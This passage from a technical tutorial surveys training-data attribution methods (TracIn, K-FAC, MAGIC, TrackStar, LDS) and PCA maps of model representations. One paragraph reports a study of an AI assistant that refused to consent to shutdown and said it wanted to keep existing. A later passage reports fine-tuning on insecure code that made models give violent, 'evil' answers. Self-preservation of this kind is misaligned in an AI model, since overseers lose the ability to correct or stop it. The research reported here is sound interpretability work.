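In the three-number example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. A step on the 6 has a training gradient of −6 and a test gradient of −2, so TracIn estimates that it lowers the test loss by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 (the actual fall is 1.02). Near the end of training, at θ = 3, the product of the two gradients is −3, so another step on the 6 is estimated to raise the loss by 0.3. The same example can therefore help early and harm later, which a score computed only on the finished model would miss. TracIn does not account for how a step changes later steps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, also points out that TracIn's ideal form unrealistically assumes training on one example at a time with the simplest optimiser.

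Other methods keep some of the curvature. A neural network's Hessian may have no inverse, so Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its weights. They also add a small number, called damping, to the matrix's diagonal, which shrinks the estimates. With damping of 0.5, the estimated shift in the three-number example would be −1/1.5, or about −0.67, instead of −1.

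Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates this matrix with smaller ones that can be inverted separately. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one matrix per layer. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, which splits each layer's matrix into two smaller factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and recalculates the curvature along each one.

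Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several outputs to explain, while plain gradient similarity did worse than both. They measured accuracy against a substitute for retraining, discussed below. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from the correction in EK-FAC, so they used plain K-FAC in *Under the Influence*.

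TrackStar, a method from 2025, first compresses each gradient. A common way to compress a gradient is to multiply it by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. Instead of the Hessian, TrackStar uses a matrix of how the compressed gradients vary together, which gives less weight to directions that most gradients share. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1.

Another way to reduce computation is to calculate influence scores from only some of the model's weights. Many developers fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, matrices of rank 8 contain 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Scores calculated from these matrices alone take much less computation, but they can only rank the fine-tuning examples. If the model learned a fact before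 fine-tuning, the source of that fact won't be among the examples ranked.

Unrolling methods trace influence back through the training run. The most accurate so far is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which is designed for one specific model rather than the average of many possible ones. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, trains the model, and then works backwards from the final loss. At each step, it computes how changing each example's weight would have affected that loss. Summing these effects gives the exact derivative without using a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

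Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the real losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were worse when they removed 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative gives only the slope at the starting point. In the three-number example, an exact derivative would still predict a new fit of 2, when the real one is 1.5.

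Explaining each output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is feasible for one output of a small model but not for thousands of outputs of a large one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many outputs together. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data has a predictable effect, and many standard training recipes aren't smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) confirms that MAGIC's validity depends on the training recipe.

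| Method | Keeps | Drops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Which weights both examples affect | Curvature | One gradient per training example |
| TracIn | Changes during training | Curvature, effects on later steps | Checkpoints, and one gradient per example at each |
| K-FAC | Approximate curvature within each layer | Interactions between layers | One pass to fit the factors, one gradient per example |
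| EK-FAC | The same, with corrected sizes | Interactions between layers | A further pass and more memory |
| TrackStar | How compressed gradients vary together | Full gradients and their lengths | One pass to fit the matrix, one gradient per example |
| LoRA layers only | The weights that fine-tuning changed | Everything learned earlier | Much smaller gradients |
| MAGIC | The whole training run | The curve beyond the first slope | Three to five training runs per output |

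*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks the training examples by how much their losses differ between the two copies. The ranking step requires only each example's loss, not its gradient. But the score is an absolute difference, so it can't distinguish examples that support the output from those that oppose it.

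### What Grosse and colleagues saw in large models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They computed influence only for the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights. In most experiments they searched at least 10 million training sequences, which is still a fraction of the training data.

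Grosse and colleagues examined an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, in which it said that it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about Anglican churches in colonial America and a coalition crisis in Israel. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a human crew to stay, followed by one about a man struggling to survive in a desert. They found the same trend for other outputs and concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly.

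Influence was also widely spread. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. Grosse and colleagues measure influence by the change in the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability by about 2.7. No sequence scored that high for any of the eight outputs they plotted, and scores above 0.1 (a factor of 1.1) were rare. Showing only the top three sequences therefore leaves out most of what shaped the answer.

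Surprisingly, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that mentions George Washington only before it mentions the presidency should therefore have almost no influence, even though it expresses the same fact.

The lists of sequences should be read with some caution. A fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models wrote the answers, but the scores concern the smaller models' original training. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they didn't know whether such sequences were errors or real influences. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the raw rankings.

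### Do the scores estimate the right thing?

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but a large network usually has many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

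Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the scores are accurate answers to a different question. They split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
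- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even with no example removed.
- The formula follows a straight line where the real response is curved.
- The solver finds only an approximate answer.

In Bae and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from small networks to a two-layer language model, the first three parts made up most of the gap. Those parts arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity, and only the last two are errors in the usual sense. Bae and colleagues call that quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained model would change if one removed the example's contribution and let the weights adjust, while penalising any change in the weights or in the predictions on the training data.

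The difference was large on handwritten digits, where 20 random examples were removed one at a time. For a simple network, influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Later work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence scores in this sense.

This is a good defence of the calculation, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can still help to find wrongly labelled data. It is less helpful for explaining where an output came from, because it describes small adjustments to a finished model, while an example may have mattered most by changing the course of early training. Grosse and colleagues, who tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, expected the PBRF to miss effects such as the formation of complex circuits. They left open how well it captures the training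 effects that people care about.

Retraining is also subject to random variation, because two models trained on the same data differ if their starting weights or the order of the data differ. Suppose the loss on an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and removing a review raises it by 0.01. One run with the review and one without it would be too few to detect the effect. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.005, a developer would have to train 72 models with the review and 72 without it. MAGIC avoids this variation by fixing everything except the data, but its result then applies only to that one training run.

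Scores for single examples can also miss group effects. The ten copies of a review mentioned earlier could all have scores near zero, even though the output depends on them as a group. Adding up the scores doesn't solve this. In the three-number example, the scores of the 2 and the 6 add up to −0.67, but removing both moves the fit from 3 to 1, and the loss on the test value stays at exactly 0.5. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. Sindlinger and colleagues list all these objections and then test the scores by making controlled changes to the training data.

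### Choosing what to attribute

The scores depend on which number the formula is used to explain. For a classifier, the first decision is which label to use in the loss. In the comedy review, switching the label from "positive" to "negative" reverses the gradient of the loss and makes it about ten times as long (0.91/0.09). Every score therefore changes sign and grows about tenfold, so the top supporters become the top opponents. The predicted label is the right choice for explaining what the model did. Koh and Liang use the correct label, which is more practical for finding the data behind an error.

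A language model's loss on an answer covers every token, including names and stock phrases that don't need explaining. One remedy is to compare two versions of a sentence. To find which training examples taught a model to write "The boy hurt himself" and not "The boy hurt herself", Sindlinger and colleagues subtract each example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one.

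*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training examples influence a trait inside the model, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The trait corresponds to a direction in the representations of one layer. The dot product of this direction and a text's representation measures how strongly the trait is present, and its gradient replaces the gradient of the output's loss. The sign also has to change, because a supporting example raises the dot product but lowers the loss.

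Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or extreme opinions. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones and trained the model again. Another language model then scored the retrained model's answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

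Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets and both traits. The highest-ranked examples also had a strong effect by themselves. Training on all of the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential part gave a score about ten times as high. Even where the two methods agreed most, their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, so the choice of what to attribute can change the list of examples considerably.

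In one example, the fine-tuned model was asked for advice on revenge and gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by topic. Standard influence functions identified data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

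They also tried two shortcuts that use no gradients. The vector filter takes the dot product of the trait's direction and each training text's representation in the model before fine-tuning. Projection difference starts with the same dot product and subtracts the one for the answer the model would have given itself. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142, Concept Influence 1,170 and standard influence functions 1,161, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like "evil" text.

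On real data, the vector filter worked best, although it needed the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked as safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. This is a strong result for choosing training data but weak evidence about which examples caused the model's behavior, because the filter only searches by similarity.

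Influence estimates can also link a single component of a network to training examples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". The most influential training texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. In small models with 14 million to 160 million weights, removing at most 10% of the training texts, chosen by influence, delayed or weakened the formation of these heads. Repeating the texts sped it up, and the same changes with random texts had little effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without these changes, so the influential texts mainly affected how soon they formed.

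## Testing the examples and choosing which to show

Every method described so far returns a list of training examples, even if those examples did not affect the output. Researchers test these lists by removing or adding the examples to see whether the output changes, checking whether the examples contain what the model had to learn, and comparing the list with those from other methods. A list that passes these tests can still explain the output poorly, because a person will read only a few entries and the top-ranked ones are often outliers or near-copies of each other.

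### Does removing the examples change the output?

The direct test is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does. Removing any examples can change a model a little, so the developer also has to delete the same number of random examples in a separate run. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion weights. Removing documents by their EK-FAC influence scores lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning and reading questions significantly more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity.

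The linear datamodeling score (LDS) extends this test to a whole ranking. For one output x, it takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on x.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. If positive scores mean support, a higher sum predicts a lower loss.
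4. Compute the rank correlation ρ between the sums and the losses, with the sign of the losses reversed.

$$\text{LDS}(x) = \rho\Big(\sum_{z \in S_j} \text{influence}(z, x),\; -L(x, \theta_{S_j})\Big) \quad \text{over the subsets } S_1, \dots, S_m$$

The result is 1 if the scores predict the order of the losses perfectly, and about 0 if they don't predict it at all. Researchers usually average it over many outputs. The correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 for MAGIC in the last section are results of this kind, from subsets that kept 99% of the data.

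The three-number example shows what the LDS rewards. The training values 1, 2 and 6 had influence scores of 0.67, 0.33 and −1 for the test value 2. Each subset of two values leaves out one of them:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.33 | 1.125 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | 2 |

The order is right, so the LDS is 1, even though the predicted size of every effect was wrong. With subsets of only one value, the real losses are 0.5 for the 1, 0 for the 2 and 8 for the 6. Ranking by the scores wrongly puts the 1 ahead of the 2, so the LDS falls to 0.5. An LDS is so hard to interpret unless you know how much of the data each subset left out. It is also a weak test of the few examples a person will see, because each sum usually covers thousands of scores.

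*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar. Because retraining a large language model takes too much compute, the researchers tested the effect of adding examples instead. They trained a finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the answer, a test they called a tail-patch.

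The model had 8 billion weights, and Chang and colleagues had trained it on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is, they retrieved the top ten passages from all of C4. A second model judged whether each passage stated the fact. A check by hand showed that this second model had misjudged 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

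| Method | Facts stated by at least one of the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, an embedding model | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Dot product of gradients | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was best at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more than twice as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

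This comparison favours gradient methods because the effect of a small training step depends on the dot product of the two gradients, as in TracIn, and TrackStar ranks passages by an adjusted version of that product. The tail-patch also measures only the effect on the finished model. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, another training step on its source may change almost nothing. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

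The size of the search also matters, because a method that works on a small benchmark may be useless on real training data. TRAK, an older gradient method, did fairly well when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong candidates per fact. The reciprocal of the rank of the first correct sentence averaged 0.401, where 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first. With all 19.6 million candidate sentences, this average fell to 0.001.

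### Do the examples carry the property in question?

To find out whether influential examples contain what the model had to learn, a researcher has to know where the model learned it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property. They then kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences are the likely source of those right answers, so a good method should rank them highly.

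The models used GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. In the first set of experiments, the property was one of four grammatical phenomena. Each test question was a pair of sentences, and a model got it right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. These are the results for the largest models, with K-FAC, the best of three influence methods on grammar:

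| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy of the full and the filtered model | Share of the top ten with the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 50% |
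| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 30% |

Some of these percentages are based on few pairs, because a pair counted only if the filtered model got it wrong. There were 354 pairs for reflexives but only 69 for "there" and 33 for words that need a negative. The filtered model still did well on "there", perhaps because the filter missed relevant sentences. In a check of 100 candidates, the filter found 78% of them.

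BM25's 100% score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because BM25 repeated the search that defined the right answers. The two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for that word. Sindlinger and colleagues had also picked out the reflexive sentences by searching for such words, after a filter based on grammatical analysis missed too many. BM25 matched K-FAC on "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on the other two phenomena.

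In the second set of experiments, the property was a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded sentences, among about 32 candidates on average. They used two corpora, English Wikipedia and the general corpus from the grammar experiments, and tested only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences.

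To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name occurred at least 30,000 times. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Only the full model got 52 of the facts right on the general corpus and 261 on Wikipedia. The filtered Wikipedia model also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. One likely reason is that a removed name such as "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the answer to the question about the Czech Republic.

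For the facts that only the full model got right, at most 35% of the top ten sentences from the general corpus contained both names, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia. These shares are low for an explanation but far above chance. The sentences removed for all the facts together made up 0.6% of the general corpus and 1.2% of Wikipedia, so random picks would almost never have matched a particular fact.

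### Errors or indirect evidence?

On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, for example Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Some sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, such as "capital of" with Germany, and some mentioned neither entity.

Sentences with one name could be real causes. A model that has often seen "Paris" is more likely to produce it, which helps whenever "Paris" is the right answer. Such sentences are also far more common than sentences with both names. The experiment itself treated many of them as possible causes, since it deleted sentences with only one name for all but the most frequent names. Yet they count as misses when they appear in the top ten, so the 26% probably understates how many of the top sentences mattered.

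Others look like errors of the method. About 22% of the top ten were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1, and they blame this for the fragments. In a text of four words, a single name accounts for much of the gradient, so the scaled gradient points more strongly towards that name than it would in a long sentence, where the name is only a small part.

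Retraining a model without the influential sentences could show whether they caused what it learned. For grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences. This is good evidence that models learn grammar partly from related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues did not run this test for facts, so it remains unclear how many of the sentences with one name are causes.

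Chang and colleagues had found the same mixture in their larger model. For facts of medium frequency, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about 40% more matched at least part of a name. Some of the others made sense as clues. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. But for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games.

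They also searched for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers from the model. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the expected occupation for Ricky Gervais was "comedian", and the model's answer was "actor". Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing. A developer who looks for a false statement behind every error will often not find one.

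Whether an example counts as relevant also depends on the property one looks for. Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million documents from the models' original training data. For factual questions, they found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For simple mathematics, they found it for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, so the mathematics lists would look like failures if only the answer mattered.

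But the top documents for mathematics often showed how to solve the problem. Twenty of the questions required calculating the slope of a line between two points. Code or a formula for this appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of them with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others similarly, which wasn't true of most factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures and did not look up answers.

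The researchers could only search a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with a stronger influence. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and the documents with those answers ranked low. Their result also shows that a short list can leave out influential documents, since a document in the top 500 of 5 million may not appear in a display of ten.

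### Do other methods pick the same examples?

Agreement between methods is the cheapest check because it requires no retraining and no knowledge of the right examples. Most comparisons have instead asked which method does best at a practical task, as the 2025 benchmark DATE-LM does. Two methods can do equally well at a task and still pick different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the scores themselves. Their 12 methods belong to four families:

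- Gradients: three versions of gradient similarity and an influence function that uses the Hessian.
- The model's own representations: the last token's vector, the average of all token vectors, and a summary of the model's attention patterns.
- Separate embedding models: two of them.
- Word overlap: BM25 and two similar measures.

They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets separately, which gave 35 models. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a set of facts from DATE-LM. For each model, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents by checking whether two methods place the same documents close together, whether their full rankings correlate, and whether one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

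Methods in the same family usually placed the same documents close together, and they predicted each other's choices between two documents with more than 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Their full rankings agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little on any measure, and only word overlap and embedding models predicted each other's choices with more than 65% accuracy. These patterns were similar across models and datasets.

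Two methods in the gradient family, gradient similarity and the influence function, produced full rankings with almost no correlation, yet each predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of documents, but two exactly opposite rankings would also get 100% accuracy, because their test fits a new weight for every input and this weight can be negative. The test uses only the score difference, so high accuracy means that the two rankings are either clearly similar or clearly reversed. An average correlation near zero then suggests that they agree for some inputs and are reversed for others. If so, the two methods may disagree on whether an example supports the output.

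Reading the lists showed why the families differ. BM25 often picked documents that shared a standard instruction or prompt template with the input. Gradients and embeddings more often found documents with a similar kind of answer. Some of their lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, which have little in common except that the model gives a set reply to both.

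The level of agreement between two methods doesn't show which, if either, is right, since methods in one family can share the same faults. But when BM25 and a gradient method agree poorly, selecting candidates with BM25 and ranking only those with gradients, a common way to save time, may discard most of the examples that the gradient method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth advise selecting candidates with a method that takes less compute but belongs to the same family as the one used for ranking.

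### Scoring a short list

In a short list, it matters how well the examples work together. Schoenegger and Roth had proposed a score for this in January 2026, in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the output and g₁ to gₖ the gradients of the k selected training examples. The score measures how closely a weighted average of the selected gradients can reproduce g:

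$$\text{score} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g - (t_1 g_1 + \dots + t_k g_k) \rVert^2}$$

The coefficients t can't be negative and must sum to one, so a user can read them as shares of importance. The unit is the decibel (dB), and each additional 10 dB means the squared length of the error is 10 times smaller. At 20 dB, the error is a tenth as long as g. At 0 dB, it is as long as g itself, which is the same result as showing nothing, and below 0 dB the selection is worse than showing nothing.

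Schoenegger and Roth tested three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on a collection of instructions and answers. For each of 1,000 outputs, they selected examples from about 86,600 training texts. Besides BM25, they used two gradient methods, DataInf (an approximation of influence functions) and LESS (gradient similarity). The average scores for ten examples were:

| Selection | Score |
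|---|---|
| Largest influence in either direction, DataInf | −22.87 dB |
| Largest influence in either direction, LESS | −22.28 dB |
| Random | −2.57 dB |
| Smallest influence, either gradient method | −0.14 dB |
| Top BM25 | 22.24 dB |
| BM25 with good coverage | up to 30.00 dB |

To select for coverage, a program starts with the 100 top-ranked examples and picks a few that represent the rest. It adds up how similar each of the 100 is to the closest example picked so far. At each step, it picks the example that raises this sum most, while also taking the original ranking into account. Suppose there are four candidates. Three are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. After the first copy is picked, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.0. A second copy would raise it to 3.1, but the fourth example would raise it to 3.8, so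 the program picks the fourth next. Selecting for coverage also improved the examples chosen by gradient methods, but they still scored well below random selection.

The most influential examples score far worse than random ones in the table, but this result depends heavily on the rule that the coefficients sum to one. If only one gradient is selected, and it points in the same direction as g but is ten times as long, its coefficient has to be 1, so the error is nine times as long as g and the score is −19 dB. A coefficient of 0.1 would give a perfect match. For a single output, a score of −22 dB is possible only if at least one selected gradient is more than 11 times as long as g. The low scores therefore show that the gradient methods picked examples with very long gradients, but not whether those examples were relevant.

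The rule also explains why the least influential examples beat random ones. If the selected gradients are almost zero, the score is almost 0 dB. Schoenegger and Roth defend this result by arguing that removing such examples would hardly change the output, but that seems a poor reason to show them. They also report that other rules gave similar rankings in preliminary tests. But without the sum-to-one rule, the best coefficients could never score below 0 dB, because setting them all to zero would be allowed.

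BM25's high scores also call for caution. A score of 22 dB means the error is only about 8% as long as g, which suggests that the training data contained near-copies of some of the test texts. Also, the coverage method chooses examples by their gradients, so it optimises something close to what the score measures.

To validate the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on the selected examples and checked whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. The 0.58 combines methods with very different results, as the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 across the three models for BM25 and from −0.06 to −0.42 for the gradient methods. A positive score is therefore a useful sign for examples that BM25 selected,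 but there is no evidence that it helps to choose among examples that the gradient methods selected.

### Rules for selecting examples

**The developer should avoid examples that rank high for every input**, the hubs described earlier. In work that Schoenegger and Roth cite, the hubs of influence functions were typically outliers or texts with wrong labels. Scaling the gradients to equal length helps. In the test by Chang and colleagues, it raised the share of facts with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1.5% to 39.3%. The developer should then look out for very short texts, which this scaling favours.

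Counting how often each training example appears, as for nearest neighbours, will find the rest if the inputs are unrelated to each other. A page that explains slopes should rank high for many slope questions, and removing it would remove the explanation. But if it also ranks high for film reviews and capital cities, its rank doesn't help explain the model's output for any of them.

**Duplicates.** If the display shows ten copies of one review, the reader learns no more than from one copy. The simplest remedy is to group near-copies and show one from each group, along with the number of copies, since they may matter as a group. To show more varied examples, the developer can pick a diverse set from the top 100, though this leaves out some that rank higher.

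**A display should show whether each example supports or opposes the output.** A list of the "most influential" examples sorted by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, mixes the two. For the comedy review, it would put the supporting example with a score of 3.82 next to the opposing one with −1.51. Two lists labelled in plain words are clearer than signed numbers, especially because papers use different sign conventions. Schoenegger and Roth, for example, give the most helpful examples the most negative scores. BM25 and nearest neighbours measure only similarity, so a display based on them should call its examples "similar" and not "supporting".

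## Drawing a low-dimensional map of representations

Ten training examples, however well chosen, give little idea of how the model arranges thousands of other texts. A map puts them all in one picture, but two coordinates per text can't hold everything in a representation. What remains depends on six steps:

1. Choose the texts.
2. Choose a layer and combine each text's token vectors into one vector.
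3. Centre the vectors, and perhaps rescale them.
4. Choose a projection, set its parameters and record the random seed.
5. Colour the dots by the correct label, by the model's prediction or by a suspected cue, such as whether a review contains the word "comedy".
6. Link each dot to its text, so that people can read what a group has in common.

### Preparing the vectors

The map should usually show texts that the model did not see in training, because a network often separates its training texts more cleanly than new ones. But a developer looking for wrong labels in the training data has to map the training texts.

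For a classifier, the natural layer to map is the last one before the output, as it was for nearest neighbours. Earlier layers suit other questions. Brath and colleagues report that the lower layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, encode parts of speech such as noun and verb, while semantic roles (who did what to whom) seem to appear in higher layers.

A developer can choose from several vectors even within one layer. Each layer, or block, of a current language model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded vectors at six places in each block: the normalised input of each part, its output, and the running sum after each addition. In their maps of GPT-2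 Large and LLaMa-7B, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied separate regions. A developer who mixes vectors from different places may therefore see groups that reflect where the vectors were recorded rather than differences between the texts.

A few very long vectors can also hide all other structure in a map. In the middle layers of both models, the first token's vector is far longer than the others, whatever the token is, so Ning and colleagues left it out of most maps. When they mapped several layers together, they also scaled every vector to length 1 so that the longer vectors of the later layers would not dominate.

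Centring matters for the same reason as in the search for neighbours. Ning and colleagues did not centre because they wanted to keep the position of the origin. For a map of film reviews, that is rarely a good enough reason to skip centring.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the texts differ most. If the n vectors $x_i$ have the average $\mu$, their covariance matrix is

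$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

The variance of the texts along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^{\top}Cv$. The first principal component, $v_1$, is the direction with the most variance, which is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) The second, $v_2$, is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first. A text's coordinates on the map are $v_1^{\top}(x-\mu)$ and $v_2^{\top}(x-\mu)$. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

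Suppose that four texts lie at (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (−4, −1), and that the sign of the second number is the class. The average is (0, 0), the variance is 16 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two don't vary together:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component is therefore the first dimension, which accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the variance. The four texts are at 4, −4, 4 and −4 along it. Each position has one text from each class, so the classes are completely mixed. Yet the straight line where the second number is 0 separates them perfectly.

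In this example, the second component would reveal the classes. In a real representation, the classes may differ in the tenth or fiftieth component, which a two-dimensional map omits. The map may therefore omit what the classifier uses even if its axes capture a large share of the variance. Ning and colleagues examined more than two components by reducing their vectors to six and plotting all 15 pairs.

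PCA always gives the same map for the same data, apart from mirror images. The same formula also places new texts on an existing map, so a developer can compare two sets of texts on identical axes. Distances on a PCA map are never larger than the distances between the original representations, so distant dots always stand for different representations, though neighbouring dots may too.

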